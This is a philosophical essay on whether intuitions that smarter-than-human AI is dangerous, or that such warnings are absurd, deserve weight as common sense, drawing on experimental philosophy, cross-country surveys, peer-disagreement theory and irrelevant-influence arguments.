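Some propositions may be secure enough to defeat any philosophical argument. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, borrows David Lewis's notion of a "Moorean fact", which is something we know better than we know any premise of a philosophical argument against it. Kelly asks when someone may refuse to be swayed by an argument that seems flawless and when the refusal is dogmatic, though he does not claim to answer fully. According to *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, a reply to Kelly, he argues that when a judgement about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, we should keep the judgement and give up the principle.

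Kelly's view favours Moore, who relies on a judgement about a particular pencil, over the sceptic, who relies on general principles about knowledge. It is harder to apply to AI. "AI will not kill everyone" sounds like a judgement about a particular case, but nobody has observed that case, and anyone who makes the judgement is relying on a general expectation that the world will carry on much as before. "It would be dangerous to build this machine" also concerns something nobody has observed, unless the machine already exists and people have seen how it behaves.

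Lewis's notion is also limited to philosophical arguments. Kelly, in *Common Sense as Evidence*, asks how far philosophy could undermine our ordinary views about what exists and what we know, and quotes Lewis's opinion that it is not the business of philosophy to do so to any great extent. But scientists have often undermined ordinary views, such as the once obvious view that the earth stands still. The case for alarm about AI resembles astronomy more than scepticism, because some of its steps, such as the claim that people will build superhuman AI, are predictions that evidence can support or refute. A person who makes a Moorean shift against that case therefore has to consider what future evidence might show, which Moore didn't have to do when he claimed to have hands.

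*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues that philosophy can defeat common sense, and disputes the Moorean idea that common-sense propositions are more plausible than philosophical claims. If that is right, neither the intuition that AI is dangerous nor the intuition that it isn't could override a good argument, even if everyone shared it.

Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also thinks Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. He starts from what the philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion to tell which of our beliefs are knowledge, but we also seem to need examples of knowledge to check the criterion.

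Universal acceptance is also a criterion for common sense, and its defenders can support it only with examples that we already regard as common sense, such as the belief that hands and tables exist. Everyone accepts that belief, but everyone has also touched hands and tables, so these examples can't show whether general acceptance or direct experience makes a belief a safe starting point. If it is direct experience, no belief about superintelligence qualifies yet, however many people share it.

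### Principle, forecast and verdict

Whether countries diverge on the danger intuition depends on which judgement people have in mind. They may mean one of these:

- *Principle*: a powerful agent whose aims conflict with yours is dangerous to you.
- *Forecast*: people will build AI that is such an agent.
- *Verdict*: all things considered, AI is dangerous.

The intuition that AI is dangerous is stronger than the principle and weaker than the forecast. It includes the assumption that agents smarter than people could well have aims that conflict with ours, but not the prediction that anyone will build such agents.

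Two people can share the principle and reach very different verdicts. Suppose both think a superhuman agent with conflicting aims would have a 90% chance of doing catastrophic harm, but one thinks there is a 50% chance that people will build such an agent and the other thinks there is a 5% chance. The first should put the chance of catastrophe from this cause at 45% and the second at 4.5%. A pollster who asked only for their verdicts would find a tenfold difference and might conclude that they had different intuitions about powerful agents.

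None of the surveys described so far includes a question about the principle itself. The nearest evidence comes from questions that specify a powerful machine. Most of Zeng and Sun's Chinese respondents saw an existential risk in Strong AI, and the Chinese participants in the study by Ge and colleagues rated control over AI as important even though most of them preferred it to have autonomy. Old stories are also evidence, since the medieval audience of the *Tsukumogami-ki* presumably understood why mistreated tools that came to life would be a threat, just as Čapek's audience understood why his artificial workers would. There is no sign that people in any country reject the principle, and some sign that people in China and Japan accept it.

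But people probably accept the principle so easily because it is such a weak claim. A reasonable person can hardly deny that powerful agents with conflicting aims are dangerous. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool can accept this and not worry at all. As common sense, the principle would override only an argument that powerful, hostile agents are harmless, and few people make that argument.

People clearly disagree about the forecast. Students at two elite Chinese universities were split on whether AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Opinions on the forecast can also change with the news. Edward Lim, who directs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, told Cave that concern seemed to be rising in Singapore as people heard about AI agents going rogue. In Vietnam, where human workers can still compete with AI agents on cost, he saw mostly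 excitement. This is one man's impression, but it is what we would expect if Singaporeans and Vietnamese people had the same view of powerful agents and differed about how soon they would have to deal with them.

Reid would not have assessed the forecast by how many people believe it, because not everyone is a competent judge of it. Even if people everywhere agreed on it, that would be only weak evidence that they were right.

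The best-established difference between countries, the one between China and the US, is in people's overall verdict on AI, which weighs its benefits as well as its dangers. Many of Zeng and Sun's respondents, for example, wanted Strong AI developed despite the risk. Husan Chahal made a similar point to Cave about governments. She said that those promoting AI as a tool for growth may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them a less prominent place in policy.

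Verdicts also change over time. Concern about AI rose sharply among young Swedes in a single year, and Stanford HAI notes that optimism grew more in some countries than in others between 2022 and 2025. Beliefs that people form as soon as they understand a proposition should not change this way.

The countries therefore differ in the verdict and probably in the forecast, but nobody has shown that they differ in the principle. The closest evidence on the danger intuition itself is still the survey statement from Jungherr and colleagues that unchecked AI could pose existential threats. If individual answers followed a bell curve around the averages (5.59 in the US and 4.89 in China), about 23% of American and 40% of Chinese respondents chose the midpoint or lower. These shares are rough, because a seven-point scale only approximates a bell curve. They suggest that many people in both countries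 did not agree even with this mild statement, which is enough to defeat a claim that everyone accepts it.

### The same split for the implausibility intuition

The implausibility intuition also divides into a principle, a forecast and a verdict:

- *Principle*: distrust people who predict the end of the world, especially if they rely on a long chain of reasoning.
- *Forecast*: AI will not become able to overpower humanity, or people will keep it in check.
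- *Verdict*: the warnings are too far-fetched to believe.

The principle probably appeals to people in many countries, since prophets of many religions have wrongly announced the end of the world. Cegłowski relies on it when he tells his audience to notice that the visitors are wearing robes. But no survey compares countries on this principle, and sensible people allow exceptions to it. For example, a reader in 1914 could have used it to wrongly dismiss H. G. Wells's prediction of atomic bombs.

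The implausibility intuition depends more on a forecast than the danger intuition does. Someone who stops predicting that people will build dangerous AI can still claim that building it would be dangerous. But someone who stops predicting that AI will not overpower humanity can no longer defend the implausibility intuition, and keeps only a distrust of prophets that isn't specific to AI.

The evidence against universal acceptance is also stronger here. In all nine countries studied by Jungherr and colleagues, people leaned on average towards seeing a possible threat in unchecked AI. In the United States, 44% of people told YouGov that AI was likely to cause human extinction, a far larger share than would doubt, in any country, a common-sense belief such as that they have hands. Even among the more sceptical students at the two Chinese universities, about one in six saw AI as a threat to human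 existence.

Both principles could be widespread at once. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Joshua Knobe (2020) similarly observes that on many other philosophical questions, something draws people towards one intuition and something else draws them towards the opposite one. He argues that these tensions tend to be surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

AI may be a subject on which two common-sense principles conflict. People in Lagos and Los Angeles would be equally wary of powerful agents and equally distrustful of doomsday predictions, but countries would differ in which inclination is usually stronger. When Gallup tested its questions in interviews, people refused to choose between hope and worry, which fits this picture. But they were mostly talking about chatbots and jobs, so this is only a hint. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask the same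 people in several countries about both principles and about superhuman AI.

### When East and West seemed to disagree about knowledge

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about knowledge. Many once took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are justified but true only by luck, and most philosophers judged that such beliefs are not knowledge.

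In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that much work on knowledge would be in serious trouble if judgements like this varied in certain ways. They added that the question was not settled, but that a substantial body of evidence suggested some of them did. According to a course handout, *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), they surveyed undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and grouped them by Western, East Asian or Indian subcontinental descent.

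In one of their stories, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for many years. He is unaware that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most of the Western students judged that Bob does not really know that Jill drives an American car, but most of the East Asian and South Asian students did not. It seemed that competent people of different backgrounds judged the case differently, and that philosophers had mistaken a Western reaction for a universal one.

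Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car study in 2015 and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication. Edouard Machery and others put two Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the US, and people in all four countries tended to deny that the characters had knowledge. They later found similar results across 23 countries and 17 languages. Some details of the judgement do vary, though. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, compared stories in which the character's evidence is genuine with stories in which it only appears to be. People are generally less willing to credit the character with knowledge when the evidence is merely apparent, but not all of the results suggested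 that this effect is the same in the US and India.

The precedent is a reason to be careful with claims that East and West have different intuitions about AI, though the two cases differ. The 2001 study used students at one American university, sorted by ancestry. Gallup and Ipsos survey large samples in the countries themselves, but they ask about AI in general. The evidence that China and the West differ in the intuitions themselves is about as thin as the evidence for differences in intuitions about knowledge was in 2001.

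The questions also differ in how much people have to imagine. The story about Bob gives readers every relevant fact, including that the Buick was stolen, so they only have to judge whether he knows that his friend drives an American car. To answer a question about AI, people have to imagine the machine, its aims and its makers, and people in different countries may imagine different ones.

Researchers could borrow the philosophers' method and supply the facts in a story. For example, a company has switched on a machine that can outthink everyone alive, the machine is pursuing a goal nobody intended, and its makers can't turn it off. They could ask people in a dozen countries whether anyone in the story is in danger. A second version could leave out the unintended goal, so that people had to judge for themselves whether the machine was a threat. If answers agreed across countries on the first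 version but differed on the second, that would suggest people share the principle and disagree about whether smart machines are likely to have aims that conflict with ours.

### Counting differences and counting shared patterns

Knobe regards the failed replications as part of a larger discovery, that philosophical intuitions vary little between demographic groups. His *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* cites 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in all. In most of them, a pattern found in one group also appeared in another, including groups in other cultures and young children. He suggests that the capacities behind these intuitions may be innate, but only as a hypothesis worth investigating. He accepts that there are exceptions. People in different cultures differ about moral responsibility, and Western and Asian participants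 seem to differ about what a name refers to.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies by 205 researchers, each reporting some difference between demographic groups. Three huge studies account for nearly all of the more than 40 million participants, and the other 97 have about 93,000. Stich and Machery count generously, treating differences of personality and thinking style as demographic, and they admit that some of the effects are small. They also point out that all the studies that failed to replicate came from two papers.

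Knobe's *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* argues that two groups can differ and still share a surprising pattern. In one of his examples, a mayor signs a contract, expecting it to help people as a side effect. Someone has secretly swapped it for another contract, which by coincidence also helps them. Americans tend to say that the mayor did not know he would help people. But if he expects the contract to harm people, and the swapped one happens to harm them too, Americans tend to say that he did know. Yuan and Kim found the same pattern in China and South Korea.

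The two sides can even cite the same study as evidence. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 60% in another deny that Bob knows what Jill drives. With 1,000 people surveyed in each country, the ten-point gap would be almost five times the standard error, and Stich and Machery could list the study as showing a difference. With 100 in each, the gap would be only about one and a half times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Knobe could cite either version as evidence of a shared pattern, since most people in both countries give the same answer.

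The gap between average Chinese and American opinions about unchecked AI is too large to be due to chance, but both averages are above the midpoint of the scale. For the argument from variation, this shared direction matters more than the gap, because the argument requires people in some country to reject the proposition, not just agree with it less strongly.

Strictly, though, universal acceptance requires everyone to accept a proposition, and agreement among 60% or 70% of people does not meet that standard. Researchers later tested 4,724 people in 19 countries and regions and found that they were 1.86 times more likely to credit a character with knowledge in an ordinary story than in a Gettier story. With a difference of that size, many people could still see knowledge in both stories, so even the best-studied intuition in philosophy would fail the strict requirement. A defender of common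 sense therefore has good reason to settle for acceptance by most competent people in every country.

Stich and Machery also show that professional philosophers can have unusual intuitions. Many philosophers have insisted that people are less willing to say someone knows something when more is at stake, and have spent years debating why. David Rose and others found almost no such effect among 3,530 people in 19 countries. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors in the US and Canada and 224 people without advanced degrees. The philosophers' answers differed dramatically from those of both the other professors and the laypeople. Starmans and Friedman suggest that studying philosophy may create an echo chamber of intuitions.

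People who think about AI for a living could also come to find a view obvious because they mostly talk to others who share it. Stuart Russell thinks it takes no genius to see the problem with building something smarter than oneself, but he has been discussing it for years, mostly with people who agree. Researchers who dismiss the danger also mostly talk to one another. Neither group can safely assume that ordinary people find the same things obvious.

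### What near-agreement looks like

Countries do largely agree on some poll questions. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, the share of people who want companies to disclose when they use AI ranged from 68% to 91% across countries. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo, 2026) reports a similar finding from a survey of 9,869 adults in seven countries, conducted in February and March 2026 by the media intelligence firm Meltwater and the pollster YouGov. Of these adults, 86% thought brands should disclose when they use generative AI to create content. Six of the countries are Western and the other is Singapore, so this poll is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than the Ipsos survey.

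The lowest and highest countries in the Ipsos survey are 23 points apart in support for disclosure, while the US and China alone are 50 points apart on whether AI products are exciting. The same pollster found both gaps, which is some evidence that the larger one reflects real differences of opinion and not just differences in how people answer surveys. It isn't conclusive, because people who tend to agree with statements would raise support for disclosure everywhere, and countries have less room to differ when most people agree.

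Although disclosure has nearly universal support, it isn't what Reid meant by common sense. It has the consent of nations, if not of ages, but opposing it isn't absurd, and nobody needs to believe in it to survive. A supporter could change her mind if she learned that labels are unreliable, or that they make people distrust accurate information. Still, with support this wide, a politician who opposes disclosure will have to explain himself in every country surveyed.

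People who find smarter-than-human AI obviously dangerous would be in a much stronger position if a survey found that between 68% and 91% of people in every country agreed with them. No survey has found this, and even if one did, the intuition would still have to hold up against opposing arguments, as support for disclosure does.

### Less weight, or none

Someone persuaded by the argument from variation may conclude that an intuition is not universal, that it deserves less weight than a shared one would, or, most strongly, that it deserves no weight.

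An intuition is not universal if some competent people understand the proposition and reject it. Their disagreement justifies giving the intuition less weight only if there is reason to think they are about as well placed to judge as the people who accept it. The intuition deserves no weight only if having it is no guide at all to whether the proposition is true, and disagreement alone can't show that. If two equally good doctors disagree about an X-ray, a patient should trust each of them a little less, but shouldn't ignore both and decide about the operation by tossing a coin.

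| Judgement | Not universal | Deserves less weight | Deserves none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful agents with conflicting aims are dangerous | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Building agents smarter than people is dangerous | Likely, on thin evidence | Somewhat | Not shown |
| AI, all things considered, is dangerous | Shown | Yes, as a starting point | Not shown |
| AI overpowering humanity is too far-fetched to believe | Shown | Yes, much less | Not shown |

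Variation between countries gives some reason to doubt the intuition that AI is dangerous, but it does little to weaken the arguments for that view. Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares all give reasons for thinking that smarter machines would have aims that conflict with ours, and an argument does not become worse because readers in another country don't find its conclusion obvious. Someone who has only the intuition, and says that anyone can see the danger, is in a worse position. She can still appeal to the principle about powerful agents, which nobody has shown to vary, but she needs a further reason to think AI will be that kind of agent.

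Variation between countries weakens the implausibility intuition more, because that intuition depends more on agreement. A person who calls a warning absurd implies that sensible people would not take it seriously, but many apparently sensible people in every country surveyed do, including most of the honoured Chinese experts who answered Zeng and Sun. Those people could be wrong, and the long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to demand strong evidence. But the sceptic now needs an argument about AI to show why this prophecy resembles the failed ones.

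Suppose a sceptic first gives the warnings a probability of 1%, then raises it to 10% after learning how many competent people find them credible. For her to be consistent, her doubts about the four steps of the basic case for doom must now average at least 22.5%, down from nearly 25%. Her doubts barely have to change, and she can go on rejecting the argument for the same reasons. But she now thinks the danger is ten times as likely, and an outcome with a one-in-ten chance is not absurd.

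## Beliefs that depend on where a person grew up

A person who no longer claims to speak for common sense still faces a second challenge, about how she came to her view. In *Permission to Believe*, Miriam Schoenfield (2014) recalls arguing about religion with a devout friend until neither would budge. Finally, Schoenfield pointed out that her friend owed her convictions to the people around her and would lack some of them if she had grown up elsewhere. The friend had already thought of this and found it deeply troubling.

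Someone could put the same challenge to a person with a strong reaction to smarter-than-human AI:

1. If I had grown up elsewhere, I would find the opposite obvious.
2. Where I grew up has no bearing on whether building agents smarter than people is dangerous.
3. So I should be less confident of what I find obvious.

This argument applies as much to someone in Hangzhou who is calm about AI as to someone in Boston who is alarmed. It doesn't assume that common sense has to be universal, and it could even count against a belief that everyone shares, if they all got it from something unconnected with its truth. But the conclusion follows only if we add a principle about when a belief's origin should reduce our confidence in it, and philosophers disagree about what that principle is.

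### How many people would have reacted differently

The first premise is about individuals, and the surveys suggest it is false for most people if "elsewhere" means another country. In the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues, roughly 23% of Americans and 40% of Chinese respondents did not agree that unchecked AI could pose existential threats. If upbringing caused the whole gap, and growing up in China would have lowered every American's answer by the same amount, about 17 in 100 Americans would have gone from agreeing to not agreeing. The other 83 would have stayed on the same side. Most of the 17 would have moved only from mild agreement to the middle of the scale, far short of finding the warning absurd.

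A country is only one part of an upbringing. Parents, teachers, friends and favourite films may matter far more, and nobody has measured their effect on intuitions about AI. Someone raised in the same neighbourhood, but in a family that laughed at doomsday predictions, might have reacted quite differently. Even without certainty, a good chance that a person would have thought otherwise with a different upbringing is troubling enough to challenge her belief.

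### Cohen's choice of university

The best-known example in philosophy is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's decision in 1961 to go to graduate school at Oxford instead of Harvard. Philosophers at the time disagreed about whether there is a real distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is ("some bachelors are rich"). Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

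In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Katia Vavova uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should lower a person's confidence. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, growing up in Shanghai has no bearing on whether AI could overpower humanity, but it is relevant to a belief about what people in Shanghai think of AI.

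Almost every belief is shaped partly by something irrelevant to whether it is true, so people who had to give up all such beliefs would have almost none left. Ignoring these influences doesn't work either. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could consider herself lucky that her upbringing had inclined her towards it. Vavova replies that a man who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists are not evidence about Maine.

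In her main example, volunteers in an experiment watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. One volunteer finds the data convincing and buys a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters later email to say that the video contained hidden images that made half of the volunteers misread the data, and that they can't tell her which half she was in. She can't reasonably argue that, because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the unaffected half. An experimenter who didn't watch the video could reasonably say that she was lucky not to have seen the images. Both women know that something might have distorted their judgement, but only the volunteer has evidence that the chance is about one in two.

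Vavova's principle is that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good reason to think she is mistaken about it, and that this reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. On this principle, Cohen should worry. Apart from his view of the distinction, he thought Harvard and Oxford equally good at teaching philosophy, and at least one of them was producing graduates with the wrong answer. He would have no need to worry if he had reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to copy their teachers, for instance because Willard Van Orman Quine, who taught there, was very charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. (Vavova doesn't claim that they were.)

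A woman in Boston who is alarmed about AI may think, setting that view aside, that people in Hangzhou are as well placed as people in Boston to judge whether smarter machines would be dangerous. If so, she is in much the same position as Cohen and should become less confident. It is harder to say how much less confident, because, as Vavova notes, people can't correct for an influence without knowing which way it biased them.

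### Whether more than one answer is reasonable

Schoenfield defends people like her friend, at least in many cases. She argues that the same evidence can sometimes make two opposite beliefs reasonable, because people weigh evidence by different standards. For example, palaeontologists may reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs.

She then distinguishes two reasons for doubting a belief with a suspect cause, that it may be irrational and that it may be false. If a logic teacher may have drugged your coffee, you have both reasons to doubt your answer to a logic problem. But a religious community and an atheist community may teach their children different but equally reasonable standards. A child would then have a rational belief whichever community she grew up in, so the only reason left to doubt it would be that it may be false.

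Schoenfield rejects the second reason because it would also undermine beliefs that no community influenced. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, weighs the arguments about God and becomes a believer, knowing that someone else could reasonably conclude the opposite from the same evidence. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no reason to expect that his answer is true, so by the second reason he would have to give up his belief. Anyone who thinks that reasonable people can sometimes disagree on the same evidence should therefore reject the demand that a belief still look likely to be true after one sets aside all one's reasons for it.

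This helps people with intuitions about AI less than it helps Schoenfield's religious friend. The friend has thought at great length about her community's arguments, whereas someone with only an intuition has weighed none. Schoenfield is also less confident about Cohen than about her friend, because he formed his view as an adult. A childhood belief has probably shaped the beliefs and standards that came after it, but a belief picked up later may conflict with standards the person already had. Many people first formed a view of AI when chatbots appeared, and some, such as young Swedes, have grown more worried since. These people have reason to check whether their new reaction fits their other beliefs. Someone who has distrusted predictions of disaster since childhood is closer to the religious friend.

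### A suspect cause and a disagreement

Some philosophers think the cause of Cohen's belief should not in itself bother him. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that such discoveries are troubling only when they draw attention to something else, such as disagreement among equally intelligent people. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view. He accepts that some of these cases seem to involve no disagreement, and that the view seems to make the cause itself irrelevant, but he argues that the view can overcome both difficulties.

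White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any students there would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, and says this is because these imaginary students would disagree with him. Vavova answers that the worry can remain even when there is nobody to disagree. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, the lack of dissent would not make the opinion more reliable. She treats disagreement and suspect causes as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

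People can disagree about AI without having reason to distrust where their beliefs came from, and the reverse is also possible. Two engineers who grew up in the same town and read the same papers may disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, though neither has any special reason to suspect her upbringing. If everyone in the world had seen *The Terminator* and feared AI because of it, they would all agree, but their fear would be no better founded than if half the world had missed the film.

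A disagreement can also matter less when one person's belief has a suspect cause. If a man in Hangzhou is calm about AI only because he has spent years reading that it will make his country rich, his calm gives an alarmed woman in Boston little reason to doubt herself. But this doesn't show that her alarm has a better source.

Learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause can give a person reason to worry about it, but not enough reason to give it up. Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*.

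### When two equally able people disagree

Suppose the woman in Boston sets aside the question of causes and considers only that someone as intelligent and well informed as she is disagrees with her. In David Christensen's standard example, you and a friend who is equally good at mental arithmetic each work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. You get $43 and she gets $45. Most people in your position would become much less sure of their answer, because before doing the sum they would have thought themselves and their friend equally likely to get it wrong.

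Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, identifies a principle that divides philosophers on whether you should move towards a friend's view when she disagrees with you. Those who think you should generally hold that you must judge how likely she is to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If you both work out your share of a restaurant bill, and you get $43 but she gets a different figure, you can't argue that she must have slipped because the answer is $43.

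Adam Elga argues for moving towards the other view with an example in which you and a friend judge the finishes of many close horse races from equally good seats and never learn the official results. If you could reasonably stick to your own judgement every time, you would end up with a long list of races that you think she got wrong. You could then conclude that your eyesight was better than hers without having checked either.

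Thomas Kelly took the opposite side. He argued that if the evidence supports your answer and your friend has misread it, her mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports, and you have reasoned well while she hasn't. A rule that you must always move halfway would treat good and bad reasoning alike. Vavova reports that Kelly later retreated from his earlier position, which resembled Dworkin's. On his later view, the disagreement is evidence too, but it doesn't replace the evidence you already had.

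The main question is whether a person who has actually reasoned well may rely on that fact when the other person seems to her to have reasoned equally well. Kelly's view gives little help to someone who has only an intuition about AI. She has weighed no evidence that the other person could have misread, and if her sense that the danger is obvious counts as evidence, so does his sense that it is absurd.

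People with the implausibility intuition may object that some answers are too silly to take seriously. Christensen allows for this. If your friend said that each person's share was $450 when the whole bill was less than that, you could reasonably stick to your own answer. But your reason would be that a share can't exceed the total, which your friend would also accept if she were sober and not joking. Someone who dismisses warnings about AI likewise needs a reason that the people giving the warnings would accept. The claim that the outcome is absurd isn't such a reason, because they reject it.

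Another difficulty is what Elga calls spinelessness. If people had to suspend judgement whenever able people disagreed with them, they would have few firm opinions on anything important. Elga answers that opponents on a complicated question such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as an equally good judge of the subject. That probably fits campaigners on AI, who also disagree about what intelligence is and how far to trust companies. It fits ordinary people less well, since many have no views on the related questions. Elga's answer also lets each side dismiss the other for being wrong about those questions, which can harden a dispute that began with a single disagreement.

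Christensen admits that his view applies to itself. He told 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if all excellent epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accepted it, though he suspects he is still a bit more confident than the view allows.

### Would each cause have had the same effect anyway?

Vavova's principle requires an independent reason to suspect a mistake. One way to look for such a reason is to ask whether each proposed cause of people's reactions to AI would have produced the same reaction whether or not superhuman AI is dangerous. If so, the reaction is not evidence about the danger, to the extent that the cause produced it. The table applies this test to fear and optimism, including the implausibility intuition where the same causes may encourage it.

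| Cause | How it could produce fear | How it could produce optimism | Same effect whether or not superhuman AI is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Stories of revolt, such as *R.U.R.* | Friendly robots, such as Astro Boy | Almost certainly |
| Religion | A sense that builders are taking God's place | A belief that objects can have spirits | Almost certainly |
| Income | More office jobs to lose | Memories of technology bringing growth | Largely |
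| Official messaging and news | Warnings by well-known scientists | AI presented as a national project | Partly |
| Use of AI products | Seeing systems make mistakes or disobey | Seeing them help and obey | Largely, for today's products |

Fiction and religion are the least reliable sources of intuitions about whether AI is dangerous. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* and Tezuka drew Astro Boy long before anyone could study a capable AI system, and Shinto and the Bible are far older than computers. A play needs a conflict and a children's comic needs a hero, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. The same story can also produce opposite reactions. One viewer of *The Terminator* becomes afraid of AI, while another comes to see the subject as science fiction and finds any real warning ridiculous.

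Income is not a much better guide to whether AI is dangerous. An accountant's fear for her job may be a good guide to the future of accountancy, but she would have that fear even if superhuman AI were certain not to endanger human life. Similarly, someone who has seen new technology make his country rich would remember this whether or not superhuman AI was dangerous.

His memory is still some evidence, though, which exposes a flaw in the test. People believe the sun will rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, and they would believe this even if it were going to explode tonight. Past sunrises are still good evidence. White points out that the cause we give for a belief can also support it, as when he thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. Similarly, a long record of useful inventions supports some general trust in technology. But none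 of those inventions was an agent cleverer than its makers, so the record is only weak support for optimism about superhuman AI. Cases in which more intelligent species have harmed less intelligent ones are similarly weak support for fear.

What governments and scientists say about AI depends partly on how dangerous it is. A government that learned of a serious danger might stop promoting AI, and the scientists whose warnings were widely reported in American news in 2023 might have kept quiet if they had found good evidence of safety. But governments also want growth, and journalists know that frightening stories attract readers. Either kind of message is stronger evidence about the danger the more readily the people behind it would have changed it in response to new findings.

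People who use AI products learn about those products but less about superhuman AI, because a system too weak to overpower anyone could be pleasant to use even if its successors would be deadly. Bad behaviour would be more informative. Edward Lim's impression was that concern in Singapore rose as people heard about AI agents going rogue. If he is right, these reports are one of the few causes that would probably have been weaker if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. They give people some reason for that concern, though they involve systems that are not yet superhuman.

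People on each side could argue that the causes of the other side's beliefs distort judgement more. An alarmed American can point to censorship and official promotion in China. The comparison with Taiwan gives her some support, since most of the gap between mainland China and the US on existential threats also appears between mainland China and Taiwan. A calm Chinese person can reply that Americans grew up with Hollywood's killer robots, which do no better on the test. Vavova's principle allows such arguments as long as they don't assume an answer about AI. But using them requires knowing how much each cause contributes, and the surveys don't show that.

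### What one reaction is worth as evidence

An invented example shows how much upbringing could weaken an intuition. Suppose a person has a 0.6 probability of saying that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous if it is, and a 0.4 probability of saying so if it isn't. The odds of danger are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it isn't. One report of danger multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so someone who started at 50% should move to 60%. A contrary report multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which returns the probability to 50%, so the reports of two equally reliable people who disagree cancel out.

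Now suppose that upbringing alone fixes three-quarters of reports, and that 60% of these say "danger" whatever the truth is. The remaining quarter are as reliable as before. The probability of a report of danger is then:

- If the danger is real: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.60
- If it is not: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

The factor for a report of danger falls to 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, which would move someone from 50% to only about 52%. A contrary report multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, so it now more than cancels a report of danger. It counts for more because upbringing makes it less likely. In a country where only 30% of the fixed reports say "danger", the factors are about 1.15 for a report of danger and 0.93 for a contrary one. A report of danger is therefore slightly stronger evidence when it comes from a country where fewer people are alarmed.

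The calculation treats reports as independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, one person's answer doesn't help us predict another's. That is false of people who watch the same news. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say "danger", which is 20 more than don't. With the original rates and no effect of upbringing, independent reports would multiply the odds by 1.5 for each of those 20, or by about 3,300 in total. Nobody should become almost certain of a catastrophe because 60 people out of 100 expect one. If upbringing fixes three-quarters of the answers, the same reports multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

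Even this figure depends on knowing exactly how upbringing affects people. If 67% of the fixed reports say "danger", instead of 60%, then 60% of all reports will say "danger" even if there is none. A poll in which 60% of people found AI dangerous would fit both possibilities equally well. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the influence of upbringing.

The three-quarters figure is also invented, and it appears to be much larger than the effect of country alone. In Dong and colleagues' data, a person's country accounts for about 1% to 4% of the variation in fear of AI. For three-quarters to be right, family, schooling and temperament would have to account for most of the rest. The calculation also assumes that the person can't tell whether upbringing fixed her own reaction. If she could, she could keep or discard it accordingly.

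### Moral beliefs and independent arguments

The same reasoning seems to cast doubt on far more than intuitions about AI. Most people who think slavery is wrong would probably have thought otherwise if they had grown up in a slave-owning family in eighteenth-century Virginia. A principle that implied they should therefore doubt that slavery is wrong would be hard to accept.

White worries that if we had to show independently that our judgement is reliable before trusting it, we would end up doubting almost everything. Vavova agrees that this demand is too strong, and avoids much of the problem by asking people to revise their beliefs only when they have an independent reason to think they are unreliable. The slave-owners' profits give such a reason to distrust the slave-owners' judgement, while opponents of slavery seem to have no such reason to distrust their own.

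On other political questions, such as how high taxes should be, people may find no such difference between their own upbringing and their opponents'. It seems reasonable that they should then be somewhat less confident. An intuition about superhuman AI is easier to question than a moral belief because it also depends on what such machines would do, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

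Defenders of either intuition can also correctly say that its suspect origin, like disagreement between countries, doesn't weaken the arguments for it. But Cohen and his Harvard contemporaries had the same arguments, and their training seems to have affected which ones convinced them. A reader in Boston may likewise find the case for alarm persuasive partly because of how she grew up.

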